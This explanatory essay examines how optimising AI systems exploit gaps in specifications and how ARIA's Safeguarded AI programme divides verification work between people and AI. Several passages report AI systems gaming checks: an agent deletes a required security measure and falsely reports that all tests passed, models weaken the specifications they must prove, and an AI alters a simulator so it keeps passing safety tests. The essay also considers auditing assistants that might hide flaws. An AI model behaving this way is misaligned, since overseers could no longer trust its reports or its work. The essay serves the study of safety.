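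## What a strong optimiser does to a gap in a specification

If a specification wrongly permits one dangerous plan in 10,000, that average error rate predicts how often things go wrong only if nothing selects for the mistakes. An AI that searches many plans for the best one can select for them, even if it has no hidden aim.

### The best of many plans

Suppose an AI plans the heating and ventilation of an office at the lowest possible cost. The specification is the thermostat's, so the temperature must stay between 15 and 25 degrees, and nothing in it mentions fresh air. One plan in 10,000 shuts the air vents while people are at work. This saves so much heat that all of these plans are cheaper than any plan that keeps the vents open. The AI generates *N* random plans that meet the specification and picks the cheapest. It shuts the vents if at least one of the *N* plans does, which has a probability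 of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*

| Plans compared | Chance that the AI shuts the vents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An inspector who read 100 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but an AI that compares 100,000 of them will almost certainly choose one that shuts the vents. Real optimisers may reach a rare flaw much sooner, because they improve promising plans step by step instead of drawing them at random.

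Most of the plans that pass a specification can be exploits of a gap in it, so an AI can be likely to choose one even if it takes any passing plan, regardless of the resources required. Suppose one random plan in 10,000 exploits the gap, and all of these pass, but the specification is so demanding that only one in a million of the other plans does. Out of a million random plans, about 100 pass by exploiting the gap and about one passes legitimately, so about 99% of the passing plans are exploits. Adding requirements can raise this share if they rule out legitimate plans but not exploits.

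### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to end badly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes that people value. True utility *U* is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and is continuous and rises with each of those. The AI pushes this proxy towards its highest possible value.

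Their first theorem is that if the process settles in one state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. *U* is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the floors are zero and the system starts with 2 for revenue, 2 for quality, and 6 each for diversity and well-being, so *U* is 16. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Raising these two can help at first, and if all four attributes reach 5, *U* is 20, the highest possible. But the AI can raise the proxy further by lowering diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each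 for revenue and quality and zero for the other two, so *U* falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

The second theorem is about how bad the result can get. It requires that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, any large enough change to the world must either be impossible or bring utility below *u*. Then, for any *u*, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails. With a few technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact for every *u*.

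These assumptions are strong, as a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent the harm. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can go below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, which is a loss if both started at 3 but a small gain if both started at 2. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

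Neth proposes the more plausible condition that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this condition holds, the first theorem implies that an AI whose optimisation settles will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the office example, it requires only that no saving on heating could make up for having no fresh air. None of these results establishes how long the decline takes.

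*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to give a very capable AI a prohibitive amount of information about human values to make a fixed objective safe, if that objective depends only on outcomes. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because causing serious damage takes skill. In the paper's example, an electricity company rewards an AI for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

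### The same pressure on raters and tests

Human raters' judgment has gaps too, and training can exploit them. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which trained models on signals that imitate human approval, the question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write less readable code and to avoid the mistakes that people usually check for. A detector that had been almost perfect at recognising models deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to deceive.

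Since then, much of the evidence has come from programming, where automatic tests often replace human raters. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studied tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so no program can satisfy both without cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on about four in five of them. In one case, an agent deleted a security measure that the description told it to keep, then reported that all tests had passed. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, which an agent can pass honestly, but it shows that a capable agent often cheats when a check and its purpose conflict.

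Biyani and Dvijotham's tool translates the description and the tests into Lean separately, then tries to prove that they conflict. It wrongly cleared about 8% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 40% for an AI judge. Its rate was lower partly because it returned no verdict on about a third of those tasks. Formal methods can therefore expose a gap before an agent exploits it. But a proof shows a real conflict only if both translations are accurate, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 certificates were faithful.

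*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that sustained optimisation against any imperfect check ends in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people wanted. It concludes that people have to keep improving the checks as agents improve. That counts against writing a specification once and leaving it unchanged.

### Passing a formal check without doing the job

An AI that writes its own specification can pass verification by requiring very little. Yan and colleagues saw this in 2025 when they rewarded a model for writing specifications that a verifier could prove about existing code. The model learned to write weak ones, so they changed the reward to compare each specification with a reference. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an always-true condition passes while a serious attempt may fail, so the always-true condition gets more reward unless the designers penalise it.

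World models can be exploited in the same way. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that build formal models of real software and must show that the models reproduce its recorded behaviour. An agent can weaken the properties it is supposed to check, or change the model only to match the expected records, and this is often hard to detect.

The obvious defence is to stop the AI from changing the specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each submission's specification with the original and penalise any change. A complete proof of the original specification earns at least 2 points and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1, while a proof of an altered specification earns at most 0. Assuming what was supposed to be proved is penalised even more heavily. With this scoring, the share of unseen programming tasks that their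 model solved with a full proof rose from 66% to 93.5% on one benchmark. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) requires machine-checked certificates, so that an agent can't pass by exploiting a bug in the software that searches for proofs. It concludes that people should now focus their attention on the specifications.

Preventing a model from altering a specification doesn't help if the specification is too weak. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a small model that earned rewards for verified programs and lost them if it altered the stated conditions. On unseen problems, its average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.58 out of 1. But in some of the logged answers, the model had met the specification without solving the problem. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero.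 Another contained a formula for the answer, and the model called it. After the researcher removed tasks with poor or trivial specifications, the best average reward was 0.25. The remaining tasks were also harder, and the diagnosis rests on only five logged problems, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier success came from weak specifications.

Not every model exploits such gaps. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems, letting each write both the formal statement and the proof, and found no systematic gaming. When the researchers separated the two steps, unfaithful translations still occurred, but in different places.

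Empty statements also arise without any incentive to cheat. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal theorem that put an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean gives a sum that doesn't converge the value zero, so the bound held trivially in that case until the paper's system added the missing condition. An AI agent noticed the problem because its job was to look for such errors rather than to get the theorem accepted.

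Together, these studies show that training against a formal check can teach a model to exploit weak specifications, but they don't establish how often current systems do this.

### Specifications that leave nothing to gain

Giving the AI a target it can fully meet can reduce the pressure. An AI told to minimise heating costs always gains by saving more, while one told to keep them below $100 a day gains nothing from further cuts once they reach $99. This removes the reward for going to extremes, on which the theorems about incomplete objectives depend. But it doesn't forbid extremes, and shutting the vents may still be the easiest way to get below $100. The model could also fully meet the target "The result must not be negative", and the easiest way was to return zero. A bounded target is safest when the intended solutions are plentiful and easy to find.

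Ammann proposes that an AI prove its answer is the only correct one, which leaves it no choice between answers that it could use to pursue hidden aims. Where this is too strict, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting how many bits of information the AI's choice can carry.

Suppose 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also serving a hidden aim. An AI that may choose any of them has 10 bits of freedom and a 64% chance of finding at least one plan that serves the hidden aim. If a program instead draws four plans at random and the AI must choose among those, it has 2 bits of freedom and a 0.4% chance per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, however, the chance that the AI is offered such a plan at least once is 98%.

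Requiring a unique answer also doesn't close a gap in the specification. Designers could make the office plan unique by asking for the cheapest one, with a rule for breaking ties. The only correct answer would then be to shut the vents, and a perfectly honest AI would give it.

### When performance pushes against the limit

The same post points out that a safety specification is usually a list of forbidden regions, not a goal. People can specify performance separately, for example by asking the AI to reach a target while avoiding those regions. This is a good answer to anyone who applies the theorems directly to the safety specification, because the AI only has to stay out of certain states, not make the room as safe as possible.

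The AI still maximises its performance objective, which can push it to the edge of what the specification allows. In the recommendation example, suppose a safety rule requires diversity to stay at 4 or above. The AI leaves diversity at exactly 4 and, because no rule protects well-being, still reduces that to zero. The rule helps, since *U* ends at about 17 instead of 14.1.

At the edge of what a specification allows, a small error causes a violation. In the thermostat's model, where it is zero degrees outside, holding the room at 15 degrees takes a quarter less heat than holding it at 20, so a cost-cutting AI holds it at 15. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the room is really at 14 and violates the specification all day. The original thermostat, which keeps its reading between 17 and 23, would be safe with the same faulty thermometer. A limit on risk has the same problem, because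 if taking more risk saves money, the AI will normally take as much as the limit allows.

Errors in the world model also stop averaging out. Suppose 1,000 dangerous plans are more profitable than any safe one, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing because the model understates its danger. The probability that at least one passes is 99.996%, and if any do, an AI that maximises profit will choose a dangerous plan.

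A safety margin would make up for the faulty thermometer, but not for the lack of fresh air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitable proxy can't mislead it, but they admit this is hard to enforce for a large and unknown set of attributes. They also consider letting people update the proxy as the world changes. This guarantees improvement only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests that the AI stop optimising when things get worse, which requires people to notice in time and the AI to let them switch it off.

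People can also limit the optimiser itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the right limit on an AI's capabilities avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the office, an AI that compares only 100 plans has a 1% chance of shutting the vents, and it may still find a fairly cheap plan. Choosing the number is difficult because people can't count the plans that exploit a gap they haven't noticed. A limit of 100 is reasonable if one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap, but much too high if one in 50 does.

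## Who does what in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to make guaranteed-safe AI work in practice. The programme started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it and directed it until 2026. It builds on the world model, specification and verifier that the paper describes, but its documents specify more exactly than the paper which jobs go to people and which to machines. That division has changed since 2024, mainly because general-purpose AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected.

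### The plan of 2024

In the original thesis, Dalrymple calls the proposed workflow a "gatekeeper". For an AI that balances an electrical grid, it would go roughly like this:

1. AI assistants talk to engineers, read papers and analyse measurements, then propose changes to a shared mathematical model of the grid. Another assistant discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and proposes changes to the specification.
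2. People audit every proposed change, much as programmers review each other's code.
3. A more powerful AI trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
5. A diverse group of stakeholders decides whether to put the controller into service.

The assistants that help write the model would be roughly as capable as a human, while the AI that trains the controller could be far more capable. A call for proposals from April 2025 describes the stronger AI as unsafe to deploy directly. It would stay in a secure box, and only its solutions and their certificates would come out. The difference in capability makes sense because a program can check the certificates, but only people can judge whether a suggested equation leaves out a danger, so they should be able to follow the work of the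 AI that suggests it.

The thesis includes an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it is

*P*(somebody is harmed with the AI in control who would not be harmed if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The formula compares the two courses of events under the same unknowns, such as the weather. It's only an illustration, but somebody still had to choose doing nothing as the baseline and one in 10,000 as the limit. The formula doesn't define "harmed", so others must. It also treats an accident that harms one person the same as one that harms a million.

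ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would develop the assistants, the proof search and the controller training. Dalrymple expected this work to make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse, since a method for making AI meet any specification could also make it meet a malicious one. ARIA therefore excluded for-profit companies from the June 2025 call for this award. It allowed applicants up to ten pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for questions about governance, security and funding.

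### Why the plan changed

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, before choosing anyone to run it. Dalrymple explains in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. He thought general models would probably soon supply many of the abilities that the non-profit running the strand was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA spent the strand's £18 million on tooling instead.

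The forecast has held up well for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the non-profit was also supposed to develop AI that builds world models. Code is already a formal object, so proving things about it is weak evidence that general models can describe a power grid or a supply chain.

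In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's programme page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA concluded was false. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

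The programme's original hope was political as well as technical. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and Dalrymple thought a convincing demonstration could change the incentives of countries and companies. They would have to believe that AI with guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and that it would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Each might then be willing to hold back if the others did. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

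This changes what people have to specify. A gatekeeper for a powerful AI needs a specification of what the AI may do to the world, which raises all the difficulties about harm and human behaviour. A firewall mostly needs a specification of which traffic it may let through, which is much easier to write. Verified firewalls would be useful against attackers who have AI, but success with them would not show whether anyone can specify safe behaviour for an AI that runs a power grid.

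### Verified software under attack

In the cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one independent "red team", which tries to break it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

The call covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending bits through wires. Such attacks can work only through the behaviour of code on hardware, so people could in principle describe everything an attacker might do. The world model then covers little more than computers, networks and the attacker's abilities. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Much of the rest involves phishing and other deception, which no proof about software would prevent.

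For one of the suggested targets, people would still have to decide what the specification requires and what the proof assumes. Many organisations use software built on WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, to control which devices may connect to which. The specification would require that only authorised devices can find and reach a given machine, even as the organisation adds devices, changes keys or withdraws access. The proof would assume that WireGuard itself works and that the organisation issues identities to the right people, so an intruder who persuaded the help desk to issue an identity would count as authorised.

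Somebody also has to decide how quickly withdrawn access must end. Suppose a thief steals an employee's laptop and the IT staff revoke its access. Other machines will go on accepting the laptop until the update reaches them. No program could meet a specification that demands an instant cut-off over a real network, but a specification that allows unlimited delay would let the thief in. Somebody has to choose a limit, such as 30 seconds, and decide whether a machine that loses contact with the server for longer should refuse all connections. A hospital and a bank might reasonably choose differently.

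ARIA includes a red team because, as the call acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. One week per cycle isn't long to attack three to five systems at once, given that the gap in the Wi-Fi proof went unnoticed for years. However, the red team will use AI and can study the systems while the blue teams build them. ARIA also requires the blue teams to publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders can keep looking for flaws after the week ends.

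### The present division of labour

The table combines the 2026 thesis with the cybersecurity call. The last column also draws on how verified systems have failed in the past.

| Task | What AI does | What people do | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Drafts and revises parts of the model | Supply expert knowledge and decide what the model must cover | That the model leaves out nothing dangerous |
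| Writing specifications | Turns informal aims into formulas | Decide what they want and settle conflicts | That the formulas mean what people intended |
| Proof search | Nearly everything | Choose what to prove | Nothing, if the checker is sound |
| Checking | Nothing, although AI can help verify the checker | Choose and maintain the checker | The checker, its logic and the hardware it runs on |
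| Auditing | Finds edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions | Judge whether they matter | That the AI shows people the revealing cases |
| Setting risk levels | At most helps to collect and compare views | Deliberate, bargain and decide | That the process represents those who bear the risk |
| Monitoring | May help to interpret anomalies | Choose what to watch, set alarm limits and respond | The sensors, the alarm limits and the backup |

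Proof search is the one job that people can hand over almost completely, and it used to take the most work. According to the call, verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The call also cites a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in which off-the-shelf language models had to write verified programs for 12,504 specifications but did not have to write the specifications themselves. They succeeded for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then.

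### A smaller trusted base, or just more specifications

Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. This is largely right for a single system. ARIA wants to reduce what must be trusted further by extending proofs down from source code to compiled code, the processor's instructions and eventually its circuits. A proof about compiled code, like those by Anthropic, doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

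But a concentrated trusted base isn't necessarily small. When a proof took years, people had few specifications to audit and plenty of time for each. Suppose a fleet of AI agents can verify 50 components a week. Experts needed more than four hours to write a specification for an entry-level program. If auditing a specification takes as long, the audits would keep five or six people busy full time. Security components are much more complicated than entry-level programs, so the real number would be higher. Faster proofs reduce the human work per system, but they can increase the total because people will want to verify many more systems.

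Combining verified components can offset some of this growth, because one proof may establish what another assumes. If the proof for the access-control software assumes that WireGuard works, and somebody has verified an implementation of WireGuard, people no longer have to take that assumption on trust. They still have to check that "works" has the same definition in both proofs.

Ammann's statement also leaves out the proof checker. The cybersecurity call lists it as a target for verification, on the grounds that AI-driven proof search will find any flaw in it. Two months after the call appeared, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which suggests that ARIA was right to include the checker.

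### Tools for eliciting and auditing specifications

ARIA has a separate research strand for the problem of auditing. The February 2025 call offered a combined £14.2 million for this strand and the software platform that stores models and checks proofs. Ammann wants tools that help people express what they want, even when their knowledge is tacit or split among several groups. Other tools would let people move between ordinary language, diagrams and formulas, look for hidden assumptions, and trace who or what made each change.

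One of the planned tools would show people sample trajectories, which are simulated courses of events that the specification allows. Someone who reads the office AI's rule "between 15 and 25 degrees" may never think of fresh air, but could notice while watching a simulated working day that the vents stay shut from nine to five. This works only if the model includes the vents and the display shows them.

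ARIA planned to judge the interface teams by reviews from users elsewhere in the programme. Those reviews would show whether people find the tools useful, but not whether the tools help them catch errors. The two can differ, as they did for the English specifications in Siu and colleagues' experiment. A better test would be to plant errors in specifications, as other researchers have done with scientific papers and simulators, and count how many the auditors find with and without each tool.

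A regulator who wants to rely on someone else's proof must also establish that the proof applies to the system in use, because a vendor could verify one version of a program and install another. Ammann wants certificates that outsiders can check independently, in some cases without seeing confidential details of the system.

### Who sets the limits

The October 2024 call offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for work on public deliberation, bargaining between groups with different preferences, and the governance of organisations that develop guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA set aside another £1 million for a later study of the technology's effects on society. The two sums make up about 7% of the programme's budget. That seems a small share for deciding what the guarantees should cover, though deliberation needs less computing power than machine learning.

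The change of plan has made part of this work less relevant. One suggested task was to stress-test the governance of the machine-learning non-profit, which ARIA never funded. The group of stakeholders that would decide whether to deploy a system has also become less prominent. The 2026 thesis still calls for deliberation about specifications and acceptable risk, but it doesn't describe a body with the power to stop a release.

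In the cybersecurity projects, the blue teams propose their targets, ARIA approves them, and operators of critical infrastructure help get the specifications right. Leaving the specifications to experts is reasonable for a firewall, because almost everyone agrees that intruders should stay out. It would be harder to defend for a grid controller that must decide which districts lose power first. Ammann wants specifications to come "defensibly close" to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. This standard is demanding, and it's hard to test because nobody can observe what a whole population would think after careful reflection.

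### Results so far

The most concrete result ARIA reports from an application is in drug supply chains. SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It then built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test such systems. The work so far is groundwork for guarantees, and it illustrates how much modellers have to learn from people before anyone can prove a guarantee.

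ARIA's list of theory projects has 22 entries. The teams were to work together to define languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates, in a single dissertation-length document. Under the schedule from 2025, they were to deliver the full definition in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven of the projects as active and at least seven as closed, though a closed project may have finished its work.

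The cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. In December, ARIA was still promising on its programme page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", so the red team has no results yet. The best evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an older American programme in which verified software withstood attacks by professional hackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA still has to show that AI can make such work fast and cheap without making the specifications worse.

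### How much depends on trustworthy AI

According to the cybersecurity call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". In the thesis, Ammann more cautiously lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI, since this "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Both statements can be true because they apply to different tasks.

The call is right for proof search, because a sound checker rejects false proofs from any AI. It is less clearly right for code written by an AI. The proved properties hold whatever the AI's aims are, but the AI could still hide a weakness where the specification doesn't apply. For example, it could write an encryption routine that gives correct results but reveals the key through how long it takes to run.

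Auditing depends much more on trust. Suppose a specification has 10,000 consequences that a person could examine, and five of them would reveal a flaw. Someone who examines 20 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one of the five. An AI assistant that picks the 20 most suspicious cases might raise that chance to nearly 100%, while one that picks cases to hide the flaw could lower it to zero. Almost all the benefit comes from how the assistant chooses the cases, and people can't check that choice without examining the other 9,980.

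Using several assistants helps because only one has to be honest and competent enough to point out a flaw, which people can then verify. That protection is weaker if the assistants share blind spots, as AI judges from different companies often do. The red and blue teams must be separate organisations, but they may also overlook the same attacks if both rely on the same AI model.

Dropping the machine-learning strand has made Ammann's question more pressing. Under the original plan, a non-profit with a public mission would have trained the assistants, and their abilities would have stayed near human level. The programme now relies on AI companies' general-purpose models, and the 2026 thesis sets no limit on how capable the assistants may be. ARIA got better provers much sooner this way but gave up control over the part of the system that people most need to trust.

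Ammann plans to keep checking whether alignment methods still work as AI becomes more capable, and whether it's safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. If the models don't remain steerable, people could still write and audit specifications themselves and use AI only to find proofs. This would cover far fewer systems, probably small components with clear boundaries, like the ones the cybersecurity teams are supposed to start with.
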